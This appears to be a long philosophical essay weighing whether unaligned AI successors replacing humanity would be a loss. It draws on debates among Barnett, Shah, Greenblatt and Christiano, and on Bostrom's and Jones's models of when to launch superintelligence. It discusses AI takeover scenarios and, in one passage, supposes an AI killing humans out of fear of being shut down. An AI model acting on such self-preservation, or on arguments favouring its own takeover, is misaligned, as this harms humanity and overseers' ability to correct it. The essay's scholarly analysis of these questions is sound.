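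Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, is less confident, partly because of how engineers currently train AI. A network produces an output, and a separate procedure then adjusts the network's settings according to how well the output scored. The network never receives the score as an input, so it is unclear how it could experience the score as pleasure or pain. An animal's brain has to do both the thinking and the learning, and perhaps feelings evolved to solve that problem. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at about 20 per cent, a number he called "very made-up". If it is right, the octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans both had to solve a problem that AI designers can avoid.

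Another question is how much would be lost if the successors felt nothing. Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza allow that the successors they propose as a fallback for a doomed humanity might lack experiences. Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), takes this possibility seriously. Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for a person regardless of how that person feels. If so, a successor with no inner life might still have a good life in some sense. It might even be one of us, if a chain of memories and intentions is enough for a person to survive and those states don't require experience.

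Erler then asks whether you would want extra decades of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything you did. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel, though neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would accept. Self-interest may explain their answer, since they are judging their own futures. He also imagines a world with no conscious observers, where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and other fields. It is hard to see much value there either, even though nobody is judging their own prospects.

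Erler also has a practical objection to the fallback. Protecting the successors from a hostile superintelligence would take a friendly AI strong enough to stop it, and that AI could presumably have saved the humans. He is much more favourable to conscious successors. He would call the end of humanity "benign" if the individual humans survived as those successors, because only the species would disappear.

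All this weakens Barnett's case less if what matters is satisfying preferences, since under preference utilitarianism it may make little difference whether the AI that has the preferences is conscious. But anyone who found the AlphaZero world empty has a reason to doubt preference utilitarianism.

### Children, corporations and paperclips

Barnett argues that conscious successors' lives wouldn't be worthless just because their goals were narrow or odd. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could take real satisfaction in each paperclip, and he doesn't see a human's desire for a luxury wristwatch as much nobler. He also doubts that real AIs would have such strange goals, because companies train them largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having.

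Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that happiness that arises as a by-product of other work would be negligible compared with what a civilisation could produce by aiming for it. Someone who used a computer to run the best lives possible would get far more value from it than someone who used it to plan paperclip factories with planners that happened to be happy. On this view, the important question is what each side would try to do with its resources. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that makes another AI happy. That seems true if the two AIs are equally happy, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's further point that selfish beings may not bother to create many others. Greenblatt also warned that he works on the problem and might be biased by sunk costs.

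How people picture AIs strongly affects which of these possibilities seems natural. In a 2018 post that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noticed that people who feel happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do, are thinking of AIs as children who spread through the universe and make some strange equivalent of art. He thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit.

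Comparing AIs to children fits the known facts about as well as comparing them to corporations. Humans make all three, shape what they do, and can lose control of them. But calling an AI a child suggests that it feels, that it will come to care about roughly what we care about, and that decent people should want it to outlive them. Calling it a corporation suggests that it has no feelings, that it pursues a single measure of success, and that nobody would be sad if a court broke it up. Each comparison therefore suggests whether AIs are conscious and what they value without giving an argument. Christiano thought neither analogy was remotely accurate.

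Christiano's remedy was to separate the question of whether an AI can be wronged from the question of whether we should be glad if it gets what it wants, because the image of AI as a child conflates them. A conscious PepsiCo would deserve protection from cruelty, but giving it a galaxy might still be terrible. He worried that compassionate people would take a yes to the first question as a yes to the second, especially as companies could train an AI to seem sympathetic. He also acknowledged the opposite danger, since humans have often treated creatures that deserved sympathy terribly.

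He still thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather hand one of them the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth. If its people came about in much the way we did, it is hard to say why our values should shape the universe instead of theirs, and we would presumably want them to be generous if our positions were reversed. He admitted that this is a hopeless way to build an AI. When he forced himself to guess, he said an unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, but that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

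### Whether the ignorance is symmetric

One critic told Barnett that it is a strong claim to say an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling people speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is entirely symmetric. In his view, an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and we should suspend judgement because we have little information either way.

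But one of two options can be a better bet even when we don't know which is better. Suppose I need someone who speaks Finnish, and I know that one candidate speaks a little but know nothing about the other. I should bet on the first, because although the second might be fluent, most people don't speak Finnish at all.

Shah's argument works the same way. Suppose human concepts can express a million moral outlooks, and humans hold a thousand of them with equal weight. One of the thousand is yours, perhaps total utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity gives your outlook a weight of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an unaligned AI holds S outlooks picked at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. Its expected weight is the product of these, which is 1 in a million whatever S is. By the standard of your outlook, the aligned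 AI is therefore a thousand times better.

The factor of a thousand comes almost entirely from assuming that the AI picks its values at random, but Barnett thinks AIs will absorb much of their morality from us. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the unaligned AI inherits the thousand human outlooks, and it otherwise picks at random, the expected weight of your outlook is about 1 in 2,000, and the human advantage falls from a thousandfold to twofold. With a 10 per cent chance of inheritance, the advantage is about tenfold. Shah offered the model only to show that drawing a new set of values looks bad when you already have one that includes your own. The model supports that conclusion, but we can't use it to estimate how bad the draw would be.

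Barnett also replied that most humans aren't utilitarians. They preserve wild habitats without much thought for the animals that suffer there, and they bring conscious creatures into existence mostly to eat them. AIs might lack the intuitions that keep humans from acting as utilitarians. "Create lots of good experiences" is also a fairly simple aim that many different minds might arrive at, just as different civilisations might all think of building pyramids.

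Shah replied that AIs might also lack humans' utilitarian intuitions, and that an AI without them won't become a utilitarian merely because it has no love of wilderness. He doubted that simplicity explains why some humans are utilitarians. He pointed instead to their empathy and their experience of pleasure and pain, and saw no particular reason to expect empathy in a mind unless something puts it there. Barnett suggested, on anecdotal evidence, that people with less empathy are if anything more utilitarian. Shah answered that almost all humans have some empathy, so the differences between them are weak evidence about minds that have none.

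Shah seems right that what we know about humans breaks the symmetry between them and future AIs. We know that humans are conscious and that some of them care about everyone's welfare, and we don't know either of these things about future AIs. But some of what we know about humans is bad, including how they treat farm animals, so knowing more about them doesn't automatically count in their favour. Barnett eventually agreed that there are some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs. Shah said that alignment work might be harmful from a total utilitarian perspective.

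Much of the remaining disagreement was about which AIs Barnett and Shah had in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean the systems that companies would build anyway without special alignment research. Engineers would still train these systems to be helpful and agreeable, and their preferences would differ from ours only in the way that employees' preferences differ from their employer's. Shah objected that this training is itself a kind of alignment, and said he might well be optimistic about such systems. People can disagree about unaligned AI because some picture a system like Barnett's while others picture one that only wants to make paperclips.

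### Replacement by the next generation

Barnett's favourite comparison is with the replacement of one human generation by the next. Within a century or so nearly everyone now alive will be dead, and people whose values we can't predict will run the world. Few of us call that a catastrophe for the long-run future. He asked Shah whether it was also "pretty wild" to trust the next generation of humans with utilitarian values, and pointed out that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. If values can change that much among humans, he argued, it isn't obvious that AIs would be a much bigger break. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running collection of his forum posts, he says he is happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who don't share his exact values. Forethought published a similar argument, that human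 values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so unfamiliar values are not a special drawback of leaving the future to AIs.

Shah would also think it pretty bad if future humans came to believe that war is the only glory and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies. He worries less about them than about AIs because they will share much more of his background, so their values are more likely to resemble his. Even if values aren't genetic, it is enough that humans keep facing similar problems, such as raising children and getting along with neighbours, which AIs may not face.

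The comparison with the next generation of humans shows that new people with somewhat different values aren't a disaster in themselves. It is less useful for judging how different successors' values would be, which is what Barnett and Shah disagree about. It also takes for granted that successors would be conscious, as the next generation of humans undoubtedly will be, when that is disputed too.

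Barnett also concludes that if you fear values will drift, you should concentrate on keeping present people alive, since they hold present values. Shah disagrees and thinks it would be much better to spread your values. He jokes that it would be strange for effective altruists to decide that the best way to build their movement was to stop the current generation from dying.

### A worked example

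The illustrative numbers below make it easier to see how much depends on each guess. Suppose a human future has a 90 per cent chance of going well, with a value of 120, and a 10 per cent chance of going badly, with a value of −80, perhaps because humans take factory farming to other planets. Its expected value is 108 − 8 = 100. Suppose also that the handover to successors is peaceful, so the calculation includes no early deaths. If the successors feel nothing, their future is worth 0.

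The table gives the expected value of the successors' future, which is the chance that they are conscious multiplied by the value of their future if they are.

| Chance that successors are conscious | Worth 50 if conscious | Worth 100 if conscious | Worth 200 if conscious | Worth 500 if conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 70% | 35 | 70 | 140 | 350 |
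| 90% | 45 | 90 | 180 | 450 |

The human future is better wherever the entry is below 100. If conscious successors would do only as well as humans, any doubt about whether successors would be conscious makes the human future better. Barnett considered an objection of this kind, in which AIs are 70 per cent likely to be conscious and humans are certain to be. He replied that AIs might produce more value from the same matter and energy, and at 70 per cent they would need to produce only about 43 per cent more to match humans. Shah agreed that there is a positive reason to expect AIs to produce more value from the same resources.

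That assumes the extra capacity goes into good lives. If conscious successors had a one in four chance of lives as bad as the good ones would be good, their future, given that they are conscious, would be worth 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 200 = 100. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that they are conscious gives 70 instead of 140, which puts the human future ahead again. Shiller can largely avoid this problem because he assumes that designers choose how well the successors' lives go, but Barnett can't, because he is talking about whatever AIs we happen to get.

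One of the first comments on Barnett's essay suggested that humans could keep control for now and hand over later if that turned out to be best. If humans could find out whether the successors would be conscious before deciding, they would hand over in the 70 per cent of cases where the answer is yes and keep the human future otherwise. Using the figures behind the entry of 140, which leaves out the bad lives, the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. This is higher than the value of an immediate handover (140) or of never handing over (100). Christiano recommended aligned AI for much the same reason, even if we already knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor.

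Barnett replied that this gives arbitrary priority to human values, and that delay isn't neutral because the people now alive would die and be replaced by another generation. Their deaths matter a great deal to them, but barely change a total utilitarian's sum over millions of years. His objection about human values is harder to dismiss, since an option is only worth having if whoever holds it will use it well. Suppose there is some chance that humans would act on what they learned, and that otherwise they would keep the galaxy for themselves whatever they learned. The value of waiting is then 100 plus 70 times that chance, which is more than the value of an immediate handover only if the chance is above 57 per cent.

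## Whether personal and family interests matter in the long run

If humans would keep the galaxy whatever they learned about their successors, the most likely reason is that they would want it for themselves and their families. The claim that such interests are irrelevant to the long run could mean that the interests of people now alive are a tiny share of all the value at stake, that they have little effect on how the future goes, or that they tell us nothing about which future is better. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a king's happiness is a tiny share of the happiness in his kingdom, but his wish for a bigger palace may impoverish everybody, and the way he treats his servants is a fairly good sign of how he will rule.

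### A tiny share of the total

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the future could hold. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ biological humans alive at once. The eight billion people alive today are one part in 12.5 trillion of that number, roughly the share that two or three cells make up of a human body. If a lifetime lasts about a century, another 10²³ people are born every hundred years, so today's people become an ever smaller share of everyone who has lived.

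The numbers grow again if minds can run on computers. Bostrom cites an estimate that one star's energy could power 10⁴² operations a second, and a typical estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. At those rates, one star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. He had simulated humans in mind, but the same hardware could presumably run successors, so we can't infer from the size of this possible population whether it should consist of humans or successors.

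Bostrom used these figures to argue that making sure we eventually settle space matters more than settling it sooner. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses room for more than ten trillion biological lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use that phrase to argue for longtermism usually mean the loss from failing to expand, although Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay.

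The argument requires that value adds up across people, so that a happy life counts just as much however many other happy people exist. It also requires that later lives count for about as much as earlier ones, though Bostrom notes that it can survive some discounting. The Milky Way has very roughly 10¹¹ stars, and so room for 10²¹ people. If a life loses 0.001% of its weight for each year it lies in the future, that many people living 300,000 years from now would still count for as much as 5 × 10¹⁹ people today. At 0.1% a year, they would together count for less than one person today. Utilitarians mostly reject such discounting, because they think the same pain is just as bad in a later century.

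For an impartial person who adds up welfare and doesn't discount it much, the interests of people now alive are probably a tiny share of the total. But eight billion early deaths would be just as bad whether or not the Virgo Supercluster is ever populated. Similarly, a hospital patient's pain is a tiny share of the suffering in her country, but nobody would call it irrelevant. The size of the share matters only when helping her would mean a greater loss for other people.

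When the interests of people alive today conflict with those of a much larger future population, a total utilitarian has to favor the larger population. Some people take this as proof that the theory is wrong, because everyone they have ever met counts for almost nothing in the total. On a person-affecting view, the 10²³ possible future beings don't count at all. Someone might also accept the arithmetic and still think it wrong to kill eight billion people for the sake of a larger total.

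The small share also covers only the interests of people alive in this century. Most of what would make life good for the 10²³ inhabitants of a full supercluster would be their own health, children and friends. Future people's personal and family interests could therefore make up nearly all the value in the far future.

### If people now alive live much longer

Unless medicine extends human lifespans, the most an AI takeover could take from people now alive is the rest of a normal life. Bostrom estimated this loss at about 40 years each for the six billion people alive in 2003. For eight billion people, the same average gives a total of 320 billion years of life. He thought a loss of that size was comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cares only about existing people would then treat the risk of extinction as very important but wouldn't let it dominate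 everything else.

Life extension would give living people more to gain from the long-run future. Given how bad technological forecasts have been, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will benefit from space settlement below about 1 per cent. If the benefit were a billion years of life, a 1 per cent chance of it would be worth ten million years per person in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years. This gives living people an interest in getting the technology soon as well as safely. It doesn't automatically favour human control, since successors who left humans alive might extend human lives too.

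Living longer would not by itself give today's people a noticeable share of the total. Even if they lived for as long as the supercluster stayed full, they would make up only one in 12.5 trillion of its inhabitants. Their share would be large only if each of them got vastly more out of life than an ordinary inhabitant does.

That is less absurd than it sounds. If today's people divided the supercluster equally, each would own 1,250 stars. Most of that wealth would be wasted on anyone living now, and Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But he also thought that advanced technology might let people turn resources into much greater mental powers and much longer subjective lives, and he saw no clear point at which more resources would stop helping. So the claim about a tiny share depends on people now alive dying, leaving most of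 the stars to others, or getting little out of owning them.

### What happens to a family in ten generations

Family interests seem to reach further than personal ones, because a person's descendants could go on for as long as the species does. But the genetic tie weakens quickly. A child gets half of its DNA from each parent, so the share that a descendant can expect from one ancestor halves with every generation, if that ancestor appears only once in the family tree. The expected share is 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/1,024 after ten generations, or about three hundred years.

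Even that is only an average, because DNA passes down in a limited number of pieces, and a distant descendant may get a piece from a given ancestor or nothing. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations in members of an admixed population* repeats an illustration of this. Someone descended from Robert Burns (born 1759) probably carries some of his genes, while someone descended by a single line from Shakespeare (born 1564) probably carries none of his. In *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, Gravel and Steel (2014) show that, under standard models, there are very probably "ghost" ancestors from whom everyone alive descends but nobody alive has inherited any DNA.

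While the genetic share shrinks, the number of descendants tends to grow until it includes everybody. Counting backwards, as the anthropologist Hawks does in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, shows why. You have two parents, four grandparents and 1,024 lines of ancestry ten generations back. Thirty-three generations back there are 8.6 billion lines, more than the number of people alive today and far more than were alive then. The lines must therefore run through many of the same people, and so must everyone else's. If the population stayed at eight billion and people chose partners at random, somebody alive now would be an ancestor of the entire species in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

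People don't choose partners at random. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built models in which people mostly find partners within their own group and only a few move elsewhere. In these models, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today still lived only a few thousand years ago, about 3,400 in the most detailed one. A few thousand years earlier, everyone then living was an ancestor of either all present-day humans or none. Olson, in *Research on Ancestry*, compares human mating patterns to a "small world" network, in which occasional links between clusters are enough to make the whole network behave much like one tightly connected group.

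The models depend on guesses about migration, but genetic data from Europe point the same way. The geneticists Peter Ralph and Graham Coop looked at the stretches of DNA that people share, which get shorter the further back their common ancestor lived. In USC Dornsife's *We Are Family*, Ralph concludes that everybody who lived in Europe a thousand years ago and had children is an ancestor of everyone today who has some European ancestry. (Presumably he leaves out people whose line later died out.)

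Tasmania is the hardest case for the models. Rising seas cut it off from Australia some 12,000 years ago, and Hawks calls it the strongest example of long isolation. That isolation ended when British colonists arrived in 1803. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians died of disease or were murdered, and within a century all remaining descendants of the Aboriginal population also had British or other ancestors. One period of contact was enough to join the Tasmanians' family trees with those of outsiders.

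If the same thing happens in future, everyone alive in eight or ten thousand years will probably be descended from every person today who still has descendants by then. You could not then favour your own descendants over your neighbour's, because they would be the same people. Space travel could change this, because colonies around distant stars might stay isolated for much longer than Tasmania did. If settlers left within the next few centuries, some families now alive might have descendants in one part of the galaxy and none in another, whereas settlers who left after several thousand years of mixing would be descended from nearly all of them.

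A family interest that reaches this far is hard to tell apart from an interest in humanity as a whole. It still counts against replacing humanity, because then nobody would have descendants, but it gives parents no reason to prefer one human future to another for the sake of their own line. A person's total genetic contribution need not shrink over time. In a population of constant size, a parent has two children on average, and each carries half of the parent's DNA. The expected total therefore stays at one genome's worth, divided into smaller and smaller pieces among more and more people, though people may not want their DNA to survive in this form.

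Probably few people do, because family interest is not only genetic. Adoptive parents love their children without any genetic tie, and a husband doesn't care about his wife because of her DNA. Most family feeling is about people we know or expect to know. Everyone has sixteen great-great-grandparents, and most of us would struggle to name half of them. This kind of family interest extends further only because each generation has its own family to care about.

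If raising someone matters more than passing on genes, artificial minds are harder to exclude. An AI that grew up in a household might be family in much the way an adopted child is. This lends some support to Moravec's talk of "mind children", though only for machines that somebody has brought up. A company that manufactures a million identical minds isn't their parent in this sense.

### Who would spend the future's wealth

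Even if personal and family interests make up a tiny share of what is at stake in the long run, they could still determine nearly all of it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett predicts that if humans solve the technical problem of alignment, they will use AI mainly to increase the consumption of the people alive at the time. He calls the preferences that would drive this *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. People largely want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and have much less desire for the universe to contain as much happiness as possible, whoever enjoys it.

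As evidence, Barnett has cited the median American household's spending in 2019, only about 3 per cent of which went on gifts and charity. He expects moral ideals to matter less in an aligned future than ordinary economic forces. For instance, whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious ones produced goods more efficiently. The pressure for efficiency would be much the same if the AIs were unaligned and worked to satisfy their own wants. This is partly why he doubts that a total utilitarian should much prefer the aligned future.

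Greenblatt replied that people with modest wants may leave most of the universe to people who want more. Suppose 10 per cent of all wealth belongs to altruists who think carefully about their values and want to do as much good as possible, and the rest belongs to people competing for status. The status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which are scarce but don't use much computing power. The altruists could then buy most of the computation cheaply and use it to run good lives.

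The result depends heavily on how much computation the majority wants. If the majority spends a fraction *f* of its wealth on computation and the altruists spend all of theirs, the altruists get 10/(10 + 90*f*) of the computation. That is 92 per cent if *f* is 1 per cent, 53 per cent if *f* is 10 per cent, and only 10 per cent if the majority also spends everything on it. Greenblatt thought computation was unlikely to become the main status symbol unless people reflected a great deal on what they wanted, in which case he would also expect more altruism.

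Another selfish reason to want computation, besides status, is to gain the greater mental powers and longer subjective lives that Bostrom imagined. These might use a great deal of it, and they are the sort of thing people want for themselves and their children. Another of Barnett's critics suspected that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, leaving the remaining wealth for moral projects. Barnett wasn't sure they could ever be satisfied. Although we are many times richer than our ancestors, he didn't think it obvious that we give away a larger share of our income.

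Neither side has much evidence. The household figure comes from people with ordinary expenses such as rent, and may be a poor guide to how they would behave if they each owned 1,250 stars. Greenblatt noted that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism. This is better evidence about the very rich, but their spending may be less altruistic than they claim. His example also depends on altruists roughly agreeing about what is good. If half of them want to fill the galaxies with happy minds and the other half want to keep them wild, the computation in his example may produce much less welfare than he expects.

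Greenblatt's point that selfish beings may not create many others also applies to humans, and there are only about 10¹⁰ of them. Barnett readily accepted part of this because it helps his case. If alignment makes a small human population extremely rich, a much larger population of unaligned AIs might have more total welfare, even with less wealth per individual.

If Barnett is right, personal and family interests matter a great deal in the long run, because they will decide how humans use the stars. This doesn't make the human future worse than a successor future, since successors might be just as selfish, as Greenblatt pointed out. Selfishness would then cancel out, and the comparison would depend on the altruistic minority on each side. He added that someone with Barnett's expectations should be very excited about a different plan, in which humanity willingly gives most resources to a carefully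 designed successor whose moral views people could broadly accept without knowing their own place in the world. Pessimism about how humans will use resources is a better argument for creating that successor than for handing over to whatever AI we happen to get.

### What present interests can tell us about the far future

How successors treat people alive today could be evidence about how good the later future will be. Suppose that half of the AIs that might take over would go on to build a good civilisation and half a bad one, and that 10 per cent of the first group would kill humanity on the way, compared with 50 per cent of the second. Out of 100 possible AIs, five would kill us and build something good, while 25 would kill us and build something bad. If an AI killed everyone, the chance of a good future would be one in six. If it left us alive, the chance would be 45 in 70, or about 64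 per cent. A total utilitarian would care far more about that difference than about the deaths themselves.

The percentages are invented, and they could overstate the strength of the evidence, because civilisations change. Colonists in Tasmania murdered Aboriginal people and the colonial government paid bounties for capturing them, but nobody could have predicted from this what life there would be like two centuries later. An AI might also kill humans out of fear that they would shut it down, and treat later minds better once it had nothing to fear. Still, a mass killing should be at least some evidence about the values of whoever did it.

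Present interests might also decide the comparison because most of what we do has effects that fade or become unpredictable. In a footnote to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett describes two ways this could justify concentrating on the near term. Doing good now may be our best guess at how to help the far future, since the values we promote might last. Alternatively, the near future may be the only part we can predictably influence. These justifications have different implications when someone has real evidence that an act that helps people today will do harm later. Under the first, the evidence is a reason not to do it, while under the second, it shows that we can predict the far future after all, at least in this case.

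A longtermist can answer that being unable to tell which future is better doesn't make them equal. With 10²³ lives at stake, a difference of one part in 12.5 trillion in expected value is worth as much as the whole lives of everybody now alive. Present interests could decide between the two futures only if their expected values were closer than that, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that they are. But nobody can estimate such small differences either. Someone who refuses to accept eight billion certain deaths on the basis of such an estimate isn't making an arithmetical mistake, because they have no reason to trust the number.

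It also matters whether a particular effect fades. The end of all civilisation would make a lasting difference to the value of the far future, but replacement by AI might not, even though human extinction is permanent. If AIs would eventually build much the same civilisation as humans, replacement would be worse than human survival mainly because of the early deaths.

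## What self-interest recommends about the speed of AI development

If replacement by AI is wrong mainly because it would kill people early, it matters that everyone now alive will die anyway and that AI might prevent those deaths. Concern for oneself and one's family can therefore favour caution, because AI may kill us, or speed, because AI may cure what will otherwise kill us. This complicates the suspicion that people who oppose successors are just afraid for themselves, since a frightened person with cancer might want AI companies to hurry even if that makes it more likely that AI replaces humanity.

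### Surgery and Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be launched. He takes a person-affecting perspective and leaves out any artificial minds that might matter morally and the future generations that dominated his earlier astronomical waste argument.

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery because, unlike refusing to play roulette, refusing the surgery leaves the patient with heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

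His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives a person more expected years when

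(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This result comes almost entirely from the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out possibilities such as uploading minds with backup copies, but it still depends on medicine stopping ageing completely and everyone getting the treatment.

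The rule also ranks a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life slightly above a certain 40 years. Very few people would make that trade. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance.

### How long to wait

People can delay launching AI until it is safer, as a patient can postpone an operation until the surgeons get better at it. In the next model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while one person in 40 dies of other causes. Suppose the risk is currently *P* and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by 0.1*P*, but gives each person a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Dying first is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is 0.025 × (1 − *P*). The gain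 and the loss are equal when *P* is 20 per cent. The exact version of the model gives a little under 19 per cent, so people should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch.

The table gives the best delay in four versions of the model, all with risk falling by a tenth a year. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Risk if launched today | Counting years of life equally | Discounting later years by 3% a year | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years have diminishing value |
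|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit of a very long life lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years and an ordinary one about 18, so the long life is less than twice as valuable instead of 35 times. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since each year of delay is a year spent in the worse life. This effect has a limit because once the later life is good enough, people mostly care about reaching it, and they can miss it either by dying first or by launching too soon. Diminishing value makes people more cautious. If ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise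 have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390, people have less to gain from a very long life and just as much to lose.

Even the cautious version involves a lot of risk. In the last column, someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a risk of about 21 per cent, which is higher than the one-in-six risk of death in a round of Russian roulette.

The longest delays come when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research soon removes the danger, so nobody needs to wait long. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and people may as well launch while they are still alive, unless the starting risk is extremely high.

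Bostrom doubts that safety research would proceed at a constant speed. Until superintelligence is nearly ready, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the superintelligent system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first few months after that point, 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends.

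If the system is still five years away and people can speed up its development as well as pause it, the best plan at a starting risk of 20 per cent is to speed up enough to remove the five-year wait, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would let the length of the pause depend on safety tests. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as research moving to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

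The plan's weak point is that the benefit of hurrying depends on the pause happening. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore require competitors to cooperate after years of racing each other. If they didn't, people would have given up five years of ordinary safety research and got very little of the faster research the pause was meant to allow.

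### Wealth and death rates

Superintelligence might also make people rich, but this is a much weaker selfish reason for haste. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent each year it runs but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, while the gain is 10 per cent. Running the AI is worthwhile until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

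How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth (6 + ln *c*) times consumption. This multiple reaches ten when ln *c* = 4, so *c* is about 55. Consumption takes 40 years to grow that much, and the chance that humanity dies out in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third. This is one source of the one-in-three threshold that Barnett borrows.

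Economists often assume that people are more averse to risk than this. If their coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, their welfare has an upper limit, however much money they have. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 times consumption, which reaches ten when *c* is 1.57. The AI should therefore run for about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, both kinds of people should switch the AI off immediately, because the expected loss from a year of use, 12 per cent, would exceed the gain of 10 per cent.

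In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A very rich person may have little use for another million dollars, but another year of life is worth more to them than to someone poor.

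Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks. His second model also counts people who will be born later, so it isn't purely about self-interest. It treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each individual has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people would reject this, which might make them more cautious.

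He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses. A correction to the code in August 2025 revealed cases in which some pause is best.

### What a year's delay costs

A rough calculation can show how much a delay must reduce the risk of failure to be worthwhile. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.78 per cent of eight billion. The assumptions are that a successful launch would stop nearly all of these deaths at once and give everyone an equally long life, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. The risk of failure is now 20 per cent, and a year's delay is assumed to change nothing else.

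Of the 62 million people who would die during the delay, a fifth would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay causes about 50 million additional deaths in expectation. Each percentage-point reduction in risk saves one per cent of the remaining 7.94 billion people, or about 79 million. The delay is therefore worth it if the risk falls by at least 50/79 of a percentage point, from 20 per cent to about 19.4.

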